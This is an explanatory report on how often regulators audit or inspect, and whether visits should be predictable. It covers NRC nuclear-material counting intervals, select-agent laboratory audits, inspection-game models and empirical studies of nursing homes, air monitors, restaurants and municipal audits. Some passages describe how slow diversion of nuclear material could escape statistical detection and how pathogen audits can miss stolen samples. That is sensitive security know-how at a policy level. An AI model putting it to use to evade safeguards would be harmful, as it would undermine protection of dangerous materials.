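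A thief could do better by taking small amounts over several years. If an employee took 0.5 kg every six months, each count would have about a 9 per cent chance of triggering an investigation. After five years he would have 5 kg, and there would be a 38 per cent chance that none of the ten counts had triggered one. Adding the ten differences would reveal the theft, because the missing 5 kg would be more than five times the combined standard error if the errors in different periods were independent. The NRC therefore requires factories with the most sensitive material to look for patterns in the results of their continuous monitoring, and to compare a suspicious inventory difference with past ones.

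Large stocks make the problem worse. For low-enriched uranium, the NRC lets twice the standard error reach 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25 per cent of the active inventory, whichever is greater. The active inventory is, broadly, the material that enters the balance calculation. If it contains 30,000 kg of uranium-235, the permitted uncertainty is 75 kg, or one significant quantity. The NRC also sets, for each site, a quantity that the statistical test must have a 90 per cent chance of detecting.

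More frequent counts would help, because less material passes through the plant between them. But a thorough count may require the operator to stop production and clean out equipment.

### Intervals at American nuclear plants

The IAEA is concerned with governments that might divert their own material. The NRC's rules also guard against dishonest employees, for example by requiring a plant's records and checks to detect falsification by any single employee. Operators count their own stock, and the NRC sets the maximum time between counts based on the type and amount of material.

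The strictest rules apply to plants with at least 5 formula kilograms of strategic material. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* counts plutonium two and a half times as heavily as uranium-235, so the threshold is 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kg of plutonium. These are, respectively, a fifth and a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantities. Another rule, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, covers material of moderate strategic significance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Nuclear Material of Low Strategic Significance* covers the least sensitive class, as well as plants that enrich uranium to low levels.

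| Material or plant | Longest interval between counts | Longest interval between independent assessments of the accounting system |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, in formula quantities | 6 months; new plants count every 2 months until the NRC approves 6 | 12 months |
| Moderate strategic significance | 9 months | 18 months |
| Low strategic significance | 12 months | 24 months |
| Enrichment plants producing material of low strategic significance | 65 days for uranium inside the equipment; 370 days for the whole plant | 24 months |

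The NRC relies on faster checks between six-monthly counts of material that someone could turn into bomb parts within weeks. For the most sensitive strategic material, a plant's process monitoring must have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 5 formula kilograms within three working days of the loss. The plant must also check a sample of its sealed or otherwise protected items often enough to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting a loss of the same size. For the most sensitive items, it must be able to do so within 30 days if they are in a vault and within three working days if they are elsewhere in the main protected area.

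The six-monthly count is meant to detect thefts too slow for these checks to catch. The plant has 45 days from the start of the count to calculate the difference, so a slow theft that began just after one count might go undetected for seven and a half months.

Continuous monitoring probably also explains why some plants used to count less sensitive material more often than others counted the most sensitive. *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, described counts every six months for the most sensitive category and every two to six months for the middle one. The middle category now has a nine-month limit, so the intervals for the three categories follow the order of sensitivity.

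The NRC amended parts of these rules in March 2026, but the six-month and 12-month limits were still in force that August. Certain plants with strategic material must report their inventories every six months, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The regulator has most of the discretion over these counts. A plant can choose its date within the limit, but the NRC can order a recount. A new plant with strategic material must make at least three counts at two-month intervals and keep to that schedule until the NRC formally approves a six-month one. It can ask to switch sooner if it has experience with process monitoring or can show that it meets all the commitments in its plan. This approach has an advantage over the size tiers used for audit firms because operators start with frequent checks and must earn a longer interval.

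### Laboratories that audit after events

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates certain dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, known as select agents. The programme's *Security Plan Guidance* lists three events after which a laboratory must do a complete inventory audit of everything under the control of a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a collection: the collection's move to another registered space, the departure or arrival of a principal investigator, and a theft or loss.

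The audit rule sets no regular interval. Suppose a scientist keeps the same freezer in the same room for ten years and nobody reports a theft or loss. None of the three events occurs, so the rule never requires a complete audit in that time. The theft-and-loss trigger is a particularly weak way to discover missing samples, because someone must notice that a vial is gone before the laboratory has to look for missing vials.

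Other duties partly fill the gap. Laboratories must keep an accurate, current inventory, which federal inspectors check using the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Records*. Laboratories must also produce their records promptly on request, under the program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*. But even a well-kept record can list a vial that is no longer in the freezer, an error that only a physical check will reveal.

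Other parts of the select agent rules set regular intervals. Laboratories must review their methods for killing or removing pathogens every year, according to a copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. Virginia Tech's *Select Agent and Toxins*, a summary of the requirements, also calls for drills at least once a year. Regulators could also have required a yearly inventory audit.

The programme leaves much of the audit to the laboratory. Its guidance, last reviewed in August 2020, states that "[e]ntities have discretion on how they conduct these audits." It suggests how thorough an audit should be after different events, including some events beyond the three in the rule.

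| Event | Suggested check of samples | Suggested check of sealed containers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or loss | All samples in the scientist's collection and in shared storage, starting within 48 hours | Included in the full check |
| Change of scientist in charge | All samples in the collection | All, for signs of tampering |
| Planned move to another building or campus | All samples handled since the last inventory | All, for signs of tampering |
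| Other move to a different registered area | 10 per cent of unsealed stock | All, for signs of tampering |
| Departure of a laboratory or support worker | 10 per cent of the samples the person worked with | All, for signs of tampering |
| Emergency move within the same registered area | None, unless there is evidence of theft or loss | None, unless there is evidence of theft or loss |

The Federal Select Agent Program thus accepts a partial check in some cases where the rule calls for a "complete" audit. A 10 per cent sample can easily miss a small loss. If one of 1,000 unsealed vials is missing after a move and the laboratory checks 100 at random, it has a one in ten chance of discovering the loss. Twenty-two vials would have to be missing before the chance reached 90 per cent, the level that the IAEA counted as high. Sampling makes sense when a freezer breaks down and staff have to move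 everything at once, but a thief may need only one vial of a living pathogen.

The laboratory also influences when an audit happens, because it decides when to move a collection and often when to replace a scientist, though not when a theft occurs. Under the guidance, an audit for a change of scientist should take place as soon as possible or practical, with no fixed deadline. The laboratory carries out these checks itself, so they are less independent than the programme's term "audit" implies.

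### Why the two fields use different schedules

Part of the explanation is that pathogens can be grown and nuclear material cannot. If a fuel factory is 5 kg short, either the material has gone somewhere or somebody has measured it wrongly. But a thief in a laboratory can take a drop from a vial, put the vial back and grow more of the pathogen elsewhere, so counting the vials will not reveal the theft.

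In 2006, the Code of Federal Regulations required laboratories to record details about living agents, such as the containers acquired, where they were stored and who moved them. For toxins, which do not multiply as living agents do, laboratories also had to record the amount moved from storage and the amount destroyed.

Toxins also show that whether staff can weigh a stock does not fully explain how its audits are scheduled. A laboratory can weigh toxins, much as a factory weighs uranium, yet they fall under the same event-based audit rule as pathogens and have no regular counts. The cost of checking large frozen collections may also matter, as may a regulator's preference for one rule across a whole laboratory.

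Regulators might prefer to have pathogens counted when particular events occur because the IAEA's method would be impractical for living material. The significant quantity would be one viable sample or less, and the conversion time would be the time needed to grow more, perhaps a few days. A laboratory would have to check its whole collection every few days and would still miss a drop taken from a vial. Controlling access is more practical. The 2006 rules required laboratories to keep a list of people approved for access and to record who entered areas with select agents, and when.

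This is a reason not to rely on frequent counts, but it does not justify having no regular count. A yearly count would limit how long a missing vial or a mistaken record could go unnoticed, even in a laboratory where nobody moves or leaves. Laboratories could also adapt a method from nuclear plants that takes less work, which is to seal items and check a sample of them at short intervals. Laboratories already inspect sealed containers after a move, and they could do the same every month without opening them. Staff would still miss a drop taken from an unsealed vial, but they would find a broken seal or a missing box without waiting for someone to report a theft.

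## In theory, should the audited party be able to predict the next audit?

Random visits would have made it riskier for Iraq to divert its uranium just after a routine inspection. But they can be wasteful, and a firm may doubt that a regulator will carry out the random visits it promises. Economists and mathematicians have used models of inspection to work out when a regulator should let the audited party know the date.

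### When does the threat of an inspection deter?

Suppose the manager of the chemical plant saves *g* dollars a month by leaving the bypass valve open on purpose. Inspectors arrive at random, λ times a month on average. They always notice an open valve, and the plant then pays a penalty of *F* dollars. On any one day, the manager gains *g*/30 and runs a risk of about λ/30 of losing *F*. He therefore does better to comply when

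λ*F* ≥ *g*.

If the audited party saves $10,000 a month and the penalty is $120,000, λ must be at least 1/12 per month, or one visit a year on average. If the penalty is only $60,000, inspectors must come at least twice a year on average.

Higher fines let a regulator inspect less often, but only up to the amount a plant can pay. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) point out in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that with unlimited fines, even very rare visits would be enough. But if a fine of $60,000 would bankrupt the plant, a larger one adds no deterrence, and the inspectors still have to come twice a year.

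Suppose the inspectors visit every 1 January instead. A manager who shuts the valve every 31 December and reopens it on 2 January saves almost $120,000 a year, and even a $10 million penalty would not deter him.

A regular schedule works much better if the violation leaves lasting evidence. Suppose the unfiltered water permanently stains the riverbed, so the next inspector always discovers the violation. A manager who opens the valve the day after a visit saves $120,000 over the year and pays a $120,000 penalty at the next visit. If he starts later, he saves less and pays the same penalty. Ignoring interest, yearly visits on a known date deter him as well as random visits at the same average rate.

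### Two months and one inspection

Inspectorates can also make only a limited number of visits. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) define an inspection game as a model in which an inspectorate checks whether a party follows rules it may have an interest in breaking. They distinguish it from quality control, where faults occur by chance and nobody is trying to avoid detection.

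In a simple model, the inspector can visit in only one of two months, and the manager is considering one violation. She catches him only if she visits in the month when he violates, and he can see whether she came in the first month. If she always visits in the first month, he violates in the second, and if she always waits until the second, he violates in the first. She can deter him only if he can't predict when she will visit.

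The manager gains 1 from an undetected violation, and the inspector loses 1. If she catches him, he loses 1. *Recursive Inspection Games* includes a version in which the inspector also loses something when she catches a violation, because she would rather have prevented it. Suppose she loses one half.

| | Manager complies in month 1 | Manager violates in month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month 1 | He violates safely in month 2: inspector −1, manager +1 | She catches him: inspector −½, manager −1 |
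| Inspector waits | She visits in month 2, so he complies: both 0 | He escapes: inspector −1, manager +1 |

Let *p* be the chance that she visits in the first month. The manager expects 1 − 2*p* from violating at once and *p* from waiting to see what she does. These are equal when *p* is one third.

If neither side can make a binding promise, both choose at random. The inspector visits in the first month with probability one third. She is willing to randomize only if visiting then and waiting give her the same expected loss, so the manager must violate in the first month with probability two thirds. Including the cases where he waits and then violates safely, he commits a violation with probability seven ninths. The inspector's average loss is two thirds.

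She can do better by announcing her odds and sticking to them. Suppose she commits to visiting in the first month with a probability just above one third. The manager now prefers to comply in the first month. About a third of the time, she visits that month and he violates in the second. Otherwise she saves her visit for the second month, and he complies throughout. Violations fall from seven in nine to about one in three, and her average loss falls by half. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* covers it, as does part of *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002).

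The inspector gains from announcing the odds of an audit because she would rather prevent a violation than catch one. If every loss to the manager were an equal gain to the inspector, the announcement would not help her.

The manager also has to believe her. Once he is sure to comply in the first month, she would rather save her visit for the second, when it would deter him from violating. But if he suspects she will do this, he violates in the first month.

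A fixed quota of visits causes a further problem if the manager can count them, because he knows when none are left. Suppose the inspector has one visit in 12 months and the penalty is the same. Her best plan is to pick the month at random, with a 1 in 13 chance for each of the first 11 months and a 2 in 13 chance for the last. The manager complies until she visits and then violates, unless she comes in the last month and leaves him no time. He therefore violates with a probability of 11 in 13, or about 85 per cent. To deter him after a visit, the inspectorate must keep open the possibility of another.

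### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to motivate

Varas and colleagues study a regulator that cannot impose fines and relies on publishing what it finds. A firm's quality is either high or low, and its profits depend on what the public believes that quality to be. Occasional shocks reset the firm's quality, which is more likely to be high afterward if the firm has been making an effort. An inspection reveals the current quality. The regulator commits to an inspection plan in advance and wants the firm to make its full effort at all times.

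The firm makes an effort today because it might improve the result of the next inspection. The benefit shrinks the longer the firm must wait, both because it values later profits less and because another shock may undo the work. If *t* is the time until the next inspection, the condition for full effort is that, at every moment,

average of e^(−(*r* + *s*)*t*) ≥ *k*(*r* + *s*)/*s*.

Here *r* is the firm's discount rate, *s* is the rate at which shocks arrive and *k* is the cost of effort, measured against the profit from a perfect reputation. In one of their examples, *r* is 0.1, *s* is 1 and *k* is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.22. If time is in years, regular inspections can be at most 16.5 months apart, while random inspections at a constant rate can be 39 months apart on average.

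Regular inspections have to be more than twice as frequent as random ones to produce the same effort. The firm is least motivated the day after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator must make the interval short enough to motivate the firm even then, which gives it more reason than it needs for the rest of the cycle. With a constant random rate, the next visit is equally likely to come soon on any day, so the firm always has just enough reason to make an effort.

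Random timing is less useful if the regulator mainly wants information. Parents choosing a school, for example, benefit from knowing how good it is now. They learn almost nothing new from an inspection a week after the last one, but may learn of a great change from one several years later. If the school would make an effort anyway, the regulator should wait until its knowledge is out of date enough to justify the cost of a visit. That produces a fixed interval, though its length may depend on the last result.

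When both purposes matter, the best plan may combine a fixed interval with random inspections. After an inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a set period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms right away and moves the others into a pool, from which it selects firms for inspection at random, at a constant rate. The table applies Varas and colleagues' formulas to the same example.

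| Inspection-free period | Share of firms inspected when it ends | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | None; all are in the pool | 39 months |
| 6 months | 21% | 37 months |
| 12 months | 57% | 29 months |
| 16.5 months | 100% | 16.5 months |

With a six-month holiday, the regulator inspects only slightly more often than under a fully random plan. A year-long holiday requires many more inspections, because the regulator has to inspect more than half the firms as soon as it ends. Otherwise, firms would have too little reason to make an effort at the start of the holiday.

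Fixed dates are best when inspections are cheap compared with the value of information, because the regulator may then visit often enough to motivate the firm even if it knows the dates. Random visits are better when inspections or effort are expensive. They are also better when quality changes quickly, because a firm can then prepare just before a known date and relax afterwards.

Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection and aircraft safety as an example of fixed inspection. Random inspection suits restaurants well because a kitchen is easy to clean for a day. Fixed inspection suits aircraft only if airlines have strong reasons of their own to maintain them, since an airline can also save money by neglecting maintenance.

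### Preventing breakdowns and producing breakthroughs

Whether audits should be predictable also depends on the kind of work, even if the regulator cares only about effort. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises a result that, when regulators can commit to a plan, random inspections give better incentives if the audited party must avoid a breakdown, while predictable ones are better if it must achieve a breakthrough.

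The regulator wants the work done at the lowest inspection cost. Assume that an inspection always reveals past neglect and that failing it ends the project. A breakdown or a breakthrough can also end the project before the inspector arrives.

If a neglected boiler explodes after 12 months on average, it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting until an inspection exactly 12 months away. The operator knows that he will probably lose the boiler before he can fail the inspection, so the threat of failing gives him little extra reason to maintain it. If the inspector instead comes at a random time, after 12 months on average, she has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before the explosion, so random visits give him more reason to maintain the boiler.

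Suppose a funder is paying a laboratory to develop a vaccine. A diligent laboratory succeeds after a year on average, and an idle one never does. A review after exactly 12 months always catches an idle laboratory. A diligent one has a 63 per cent chance of finishing before then, so the funder has to pay for its review only 37 per cent of the time. A random visit that comes after 12 months on average would also always catch an idle laboratory, but it would come before a diligent one had finished 50 per cent of the time. The fixed date is therefore cheaper and, ignoring interest, deters idleness just as well.

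If neglect does not affect how long a project lasts, neither kind of timing has this advantage. The argument for fixed reviews also depends on evidence of neglect lasting until the review. If a laboratory can make up for ten idle months by working hard in the last two, it can hide its neglect from a fixed review, like the manager who shuts his valve on 31 December, and random visits are again better.

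Imperfect inspections are a reason to make audits more predictable. If an inspector may miss recent neglect, a second visit soon after the first will probably give the same result, so it makes sense to space visits out. Even for maintenance work, the best plan may then be a fixed interval, or an inspection-free period followed by random visits.

### When the regulator cannot commit

All the random plans above assume that the regulator will carry them out. But a regulator that believes a plant is complying has a reason not to inspect it, because a visit costs money and will only confirm what the regulator already thinks. If the manager expects this, he stops complying. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of Achim and Knoepfle's paper, cites theoretical work showing that full compliance is impossible in a one-off encounter of this kind.

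In a long relationship, fixed dates can solve the problem. If the inspectors are due on 1 March and do not appear, the manager concludes that the regulator has stopped watching and cuts his effort. The regulator wants to avoid this, so it keeps to the schedule. If the dates are random and secret, the manager cannot tell whether the regulator skipped an audit or none was due that year, so the regulator can save money by skipping audits without his noticing.

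Achim and Knoepfle prove that a regulator in this position gains nothing from random timing. Suppose it plans to toss a coin and visit in either month 6 or month 18. It will follow the coin toss only if it does equally well in the long run with either date, since otherwise it would choose the better one. In that case it loses nothing by always visiting in month 6, and Achim and Knoepfle show that it can do so without weakening the manager's incentives.

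Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that this may help explain why aircraft inspections are periodic. Varas and colleagues had attributed the practice to the value of the information. Both explanations predict the same schedule, so observing it cannot show which is right.

A regulator can sometimes make a random plan credible. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national supervisor, BaFin, schedules audits, and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, carries them out. The body that chooses the dates does not pay for the visits, so it has less reason to skip them. A regulator with many firms can also inspect a fixed share of them each year and publish the results. Firms can then see that inspections are taking place without knowing when their own turn will come.

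### How self-reporting can work

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the firm always knows whether it is complying, and it reports this to the regulator. Even a careful firm sometimes falls out of compliance by accident. The regulator can fine the firm, but only up to the point where the firm would rather close.

While the firm reports compliance, inspectors visit at regular intervals, and a firm caught lying pays the maximum penalty. If the firm admits a breach, inspections stop, but it pays an immediate fine and a further fine for as long as the breach lasts. Once it reports that it has fixed the breach, inspections resume after one full interval.

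Suppose the plant spends $100,000 a year on compliance and would close rather than lose more than $2.75 million. Shocks arrive once a year on average, and after each one a careful plant has an 80 per cent chance of being compliant. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year. Achim and Knoepfle's formulas then give one inspection every 22 months, a continuing fine of about $192,000 a year during a breach, and the following fines for admitting the breach.

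| When the plant admits a new breach | Immediate fine |
|---|---|
| Just after an inspection | Almost nothing |
| 6 months after an inspection | $115,000 |
| 12 months after | $286,000 |
| Just before the next inspection, at 22 months | $832,000 |

The fine rises to stop the manager from hiding a breach and hoping to fix it before the inspectors arrive. He has plenty of time to do that soon after a visit, so the regulator has to set a low fine for prompt admission and a high one for delay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also reduces penalties for firms that promptly disclose violations they find themselves.

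If the same regulator could commit to random visits, it would need only one every ten years on average while the plant reported compliance. The manager would always face some risk of an immediate visit. He would also have more to lose by lying, because admitting noncompliance late would no longer bring the large fines it does under the fixed schedule.

Ten years between inspections is too long for most real regulators. In the model, the plant notices every breach and admits it at once, so inspections never discover anything and serve only to ensure that it reports honestly. At a real plant, a fault that the staff missed could go undetected for a decade.

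Self-reporting also depends on penalties large enough to deter lying. Achim and Knoepfle cite an environmental model by Kim (2015) in which random inspections are best when fines are large enough to elicit truthful reports, and periodic inspections are better when fines are too small.

### What the models leave out

These models count the burden of an inspection on the regulator but not on the audited party. A factory that has to stop production for a count would find surprise visits much more disruptive than planned ones. Varas and colleagues note that the regulator could use this burden as an incentive by visiting good firms less often and bad firms more often. This is a reason for a risk-based schedule apart from the information that inspections provide.

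Inspectors in the models are honest and never tired. In practice, an official who knows the date of a surprise audit can sell it to the firm, which a published schedule prevents. A fixed schedule may still allow corruption if the firm can arrange to get the same inspector each time. An exhausted inspector may also miss an open valve, so a plan that looks cheap because it needs few visits could fail if each inspection is poor.

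Random visits also make staffing harder to plan. Suppose an inspectorate visits each of 120 plants at random, once a year on average. It would make ten visits in an average month, but 16 or more in about one month in 20. It could instead draw ten plants by lot every month, keeping recently visited plants in the draw. Its workload would then be steady, and each plant would always face a one in twelve chance of a visit next month.

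Most of the results also exclude outside news, such as complaints and accidents. Varas and colleagues examine some cases with news in an appendix. When bad news tends to reveal poor quality, the regulator should often inspect more after such news arrives, and less as a firm's reputation improves. This supports adding event-triggered audits to either kind of schedule.

### Can self-reporting replace inspections?

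None of these models lets the audited party choose the frequency of inspections on its own. In the simplest one, a manager who could choose it and wanted to keep the valve open would set λ to zero, and no penalty would then deter him.

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the firm can stop the inspections only by admitting a breach and accepting a penalty. Varas and colleagues discuss another limited role for the firm, in which it can request a new inspection after failing one and improving, as New York restaurants can. The request is useful to the regulator because a firm with a bad result gains from another inspection only if it has improved.

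Self-reporting can therefore replace inspections that would only discover a breach the firm has already admitted. Regulators still need to inspect firms that claim to comply, because otherwise any firm could claim to comply whether or not it did.

Achim and Knoepfle cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. From the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save money, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed them largely on "grossly insufficient oversight". In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the regulator keeps inspecting the firm that reports compliance.

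## What do audited parties do when they can predict the next inspection?

According to the models, a firm that knows roughly when inspectors will return has least reason to make an effort just after they leave. It is hard to check whether real firms behave this way, because inspectors usually see a firm only on the days they visit. Economists have worked around this problem in studies of nursing homes, air pollution, restaurants and local government.

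Unannounced inspections are often easy to predict. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, plotted the timing of visits in nine American inspection programmes, including those for restaurants, mines, public housing and drug factories. In every programme, the time since the last visit was a good predictor of whether the next one was close.

### Slackening, preparation and lasting improvement

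An audited party may become less careful after a visit because the next one is far off. It may also prepare as the next visit approaches, or it may improve permanently, for example by fixing a fault that inspectors pointed out.

These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the chemical plant spends 20 hours a week maintaining its filters in June and 30 in December, shortly before its January inspection. It may normally spend 30 hours and have slackened over the summer, or it may normally spend 20 and have made a special effort for the inspectors. An inspector who finds clean filters every January might conclude that the plant has improved for good. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much maintenance the plant would do if nobody inspected it, and whether its effort stays higher long after a visit.

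Follow-up visits help when audited parties slacken after an inspection, and hiding the date helps when they prepare for one. The exact timing of inspections matters much less if they cause lasting improvement.

### Nursing homes between inspections

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi had unusually good data on what happens between inspections of American nursing homes. They combined the inspection dates with daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and the death records of Medicare patients from 2013 to 2019.

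They measured the predicted risk of inspection as a hazard rate, the chance that inspectors come in a given week if they have not come since the last inspection. If 1,000 homes reach week 50 without a new inspection and inspectors visit 80 of them that week, the hazard is 8 per cent. The actual hazard stays close to zero until about week 35 and then climbs steeply. About 74 per cent of inspections happen 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Because states must return within 15 months, staff at a home that has gone a year without a visit know that one is probably near.

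To measure effort, Gandhi and colleagues combined nine indicators into one index. Most concern staffing, such as total hours per resident, nurses' hours and weekend hours. Two concern care: the share of residents whom staff do not physically restrain and the share whom they do not give antipsychotic drugs. The index gives more weight to indicators that tend to rise and fall together. The researchers then compared the index in each week of the cycle with its level in week 30, allowing for permanent differences between homes and for events that affected all homes in the same week, such as holidays.

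Effort jumps during the inspection. For about 20 weeks afterward, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its faults, effort declines but stays above its mid-cycle level. It then stays flat until the chance of another inspection starts to rise, when effort climbs again. Outside the inspection week, total staffing varies over the cycle by at most about three minutes per resident per day.

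Higher effort also goes with lower patient mortality over the next four weeks, by 5.4 per cent, or about two deaths per 1,000 patients, for each standard deviation of effort. A standard deviation here measures how much a home's effort normally varies from week to week. The predictable rise and fall in effort is only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which corresponds to about three deaths per 10,000 patients.

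The change in survival does not seem to come from homes admitting healthier patients at certain times. Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, such as age and illnesses, and these predictions barely changed over the cycle. The pattern also persisted when they counted deaths over a full year, which suggests that better care did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. Most of the effect came from patients in their first 90 days at a home.

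Homes do not seem to have received tip-offs about the exact date, since staffing rose on the day inspectors arrived but not in the three weeks before. The slow rise over the preceding months therefore looks like a response to the growing risk of inspection. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles also increased their effort sooner.

The evidence for slackening is less clear than the evidence for preparation. Staffing fell right after the last follow-up visit, which suggests that homes relax once nobody is likely to check on them. But every home in the data expected another inspection eventually, so the data can't show how much effort a home would make if inspections stopped. Staffing during the quiet weeks in the middle of the cycle may reflect slackening, or it may be the normal level. The comparison of weeks within a cycle also didn't test whether homes improved from one inspection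 to the next.

### The same number of visits at less predictable times

Nobody has tried fully unpredictable inspections across American nursing homes, so Gandhi and colleagues simulated them. In their model, a home decides each week how much effort to make. More effort reduces the number of faults that inspectors will find if they come, but it costs money, and changing the level quickly costs extra. Recent effort reduces faults much more than effort made months earlier, which gives homes a reason to wait until an inspection is likely before doing more.

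The simulations depend on how effort responds to the weekly risk of inspection. Raising that risk from 0 to 2 per cent increases effort more than raising it from 8 to 10 per cent, so a regulator can get more effort on average by spreading the same risk evenly over the year. With one visit every 53 weeks on average, that is a risk of about 1.9 per cent every week.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Lives saved per 1,000 inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
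|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 53 weeks | 771 | 50 | 56% |
| Current timing | 886 | 57 | 56% |
| Equally likely in every week | 978 | 63 | 55% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 57 | 59% |
| Equally likely in every week, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 63 | 57% |

Unpredictable timing would save 92 more lives a year than current timing, about as many as a 10 per cent increase in inspections, or roughly 1,550 extra visits. The regulator would know slightly less about the quality of homes, because some would go a long time without a visit. In the model, the loss of information is small because about half of the differences in quality are permanent, and the regulator eventually learns those under any schedule.

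An earlier version, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated without peer review, put the gain from unpredictable timing at 12 per cent instead of 10. The 2026 version claims that adding inspections saves 50 per cent more lives when timing is unpredictable than under the current system, but its results imply a difference of only 9 per cent. In those results, 25 per cent more inspections would save about 247 extra lives with unpredictable timing and 226 with current timing.

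The main weakness is that the gain comes from a model of how homes would respond to a system they have never experienced. The estimate of 92 lives has a narrow margin of error, from 88 to 96, but that margin holds only if the model is right and extra effort saves as many lives when homes spread it over the year.

The law would also have to change, because if inspections were equally likely every week, about 29 per cent of the gaps between them would exceed the present 15-month limit. A state could make inspections less regular while staying within the limit, but Gandhi and colleagues' figure of 92 lives does not apply to that compromise.

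### Air pollution on monitored days

Many American air monitors record fine particles only one day in six, because staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. It uses the readings to decide whether a county meets national limits, and a county that fails faces tighter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where monitors ran every sixth day. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Few natural causes could explain this gap, since neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap near monitors that recorded every day.

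The gap was largest when a county was in danger of failing. It exceeded 7 per cent when fine particles had averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit, in the previous month. There was no gap when pollution was far below the limit.

A 7 per cent gap could change a county's result. Suppose a county's true average is 15.5 micrograms, just over the limit. If its ground-level air followed the satellite pattern and the gap lasted, its monitor would record about 14.6 micrograms and the county would pass.

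Unlike the nursing-home data, the air data include places where monitoring stopped. When the EPA's network retired a monitor, pollution rose on the days it would have monitored and changed little on other days. This suggests that polluters had been making a special effort on monitored days, rather than slackening on other days or moving their pollution from one day to another. The effort ended when the monitoring did, so there is no sign of lasting improvement.

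Zou found evidence that local governments took part. When they expect bad air, many cities warn people to drive less and save energy. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue these warnings on a monitored day. Monitoring affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Zou suspected that officials also coordinated with industry but could not observe this directly. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often have spare capacity and can shift production more easily than power stations that run day and night.

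The satellite is an imperfect check. It passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures particles in the whole column of air, whereas a ground monitor samples the air around it for 24 hours. Satellite data also cannot show who reduced their pollution. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they do not explain why the gap followed the EPA's calendar and disappeared when monitors closed.

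More frequent monitoring may prevent most of this behaviour. At sites that recorded one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 per cent, and Zou could not distinguish it from zero. A gap did appear, however, at such sites far from a monitor that recorded every day.

### When the inspector is already in the building

Restaurants may need much less warning to prepare. Los Angeles County inspects food businesses without notice, but several often share a hotel, grocery store or food court. If an inspector visits more than one on the same day, staff at the later ones may hear that she is there before she reaches them.

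Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 9,545 inspections of 1,913 such businesses between October 2015 and March 2018. He compared each business's results on days when inspectors visited only that business at its site with its results on days when they visited several, so that a careful hotel kitchen was not compared with a careless food stall.

When a business was the only one inspected, inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations and 16.3 per cent more major critical violations, the most serious kind. That is about one extra violation in every four inspections and one extra major critical violation in every 36.

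Makofske considers these figures a minimum because, when an inspector visits several businesses on the same day, the first gets no warning, and the data do not show which one was first. At a site with two businesses, half of the inspections he counted as predictable would have been surprises, so the effect of a warning would be about twice his estimate.

Makofske's estimate may be too high, because an inspector with four kitchens to visit in a day may spend less time in each and find fewer faults, even if nobody has cleaned up. His comparison cannot separate this effect from preparation by the staff. It also cannot measure slackening or lasting improvement, because he had data on each kitchen only from inspections.

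### Audits before and after elections

In Puerto Rico, an independent comptroller audits municipal governments in an order fixed in the 1950s. A mayor can therefore predict whether the next report will come out before an election, when voters are most likely to use it, or afterwards. Since the order does not depend on how corrupt a town is, researchers can compare towns whose reports come out before an election with those whose reports come out after.

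*Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose audit reports came out before an election. A manuscript of the paper, which used audits of all 78 municipalities from 1987 to 2005, puts the reduction at about 67 per cent. By the next round of audits, however, the municipalities with pre-election reports were no less corrupt than the others, even though voters had re-elected more of their mayors. The mayors apparently behaved well while an audit threatened their re-election, then took advantage of the good reputation this gave them.

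A mayor who expects an audit has to prepare for much longer than a restaurant that does a quick clean before an inspection. The auditors examine accounts and contracts from the whole period since the previous audit, so he has to avoid corruption, or at least avoid leaving evidence of it, for much of his term.

As evidence on timing, the study's main weakness is that every municipality had a predictable audit. It shows that mayors respond to an audit they expect before an election, but not whether a random schedule would make them more or less honest. Under the fixed order, some mayors have a strong reason to behave, while others know they are fairly safe until after the vote. A random order would remove that reassurance, but it would also weaken the threat for mayors who now expect an early report. The study also measures only the corruption that auditors find.

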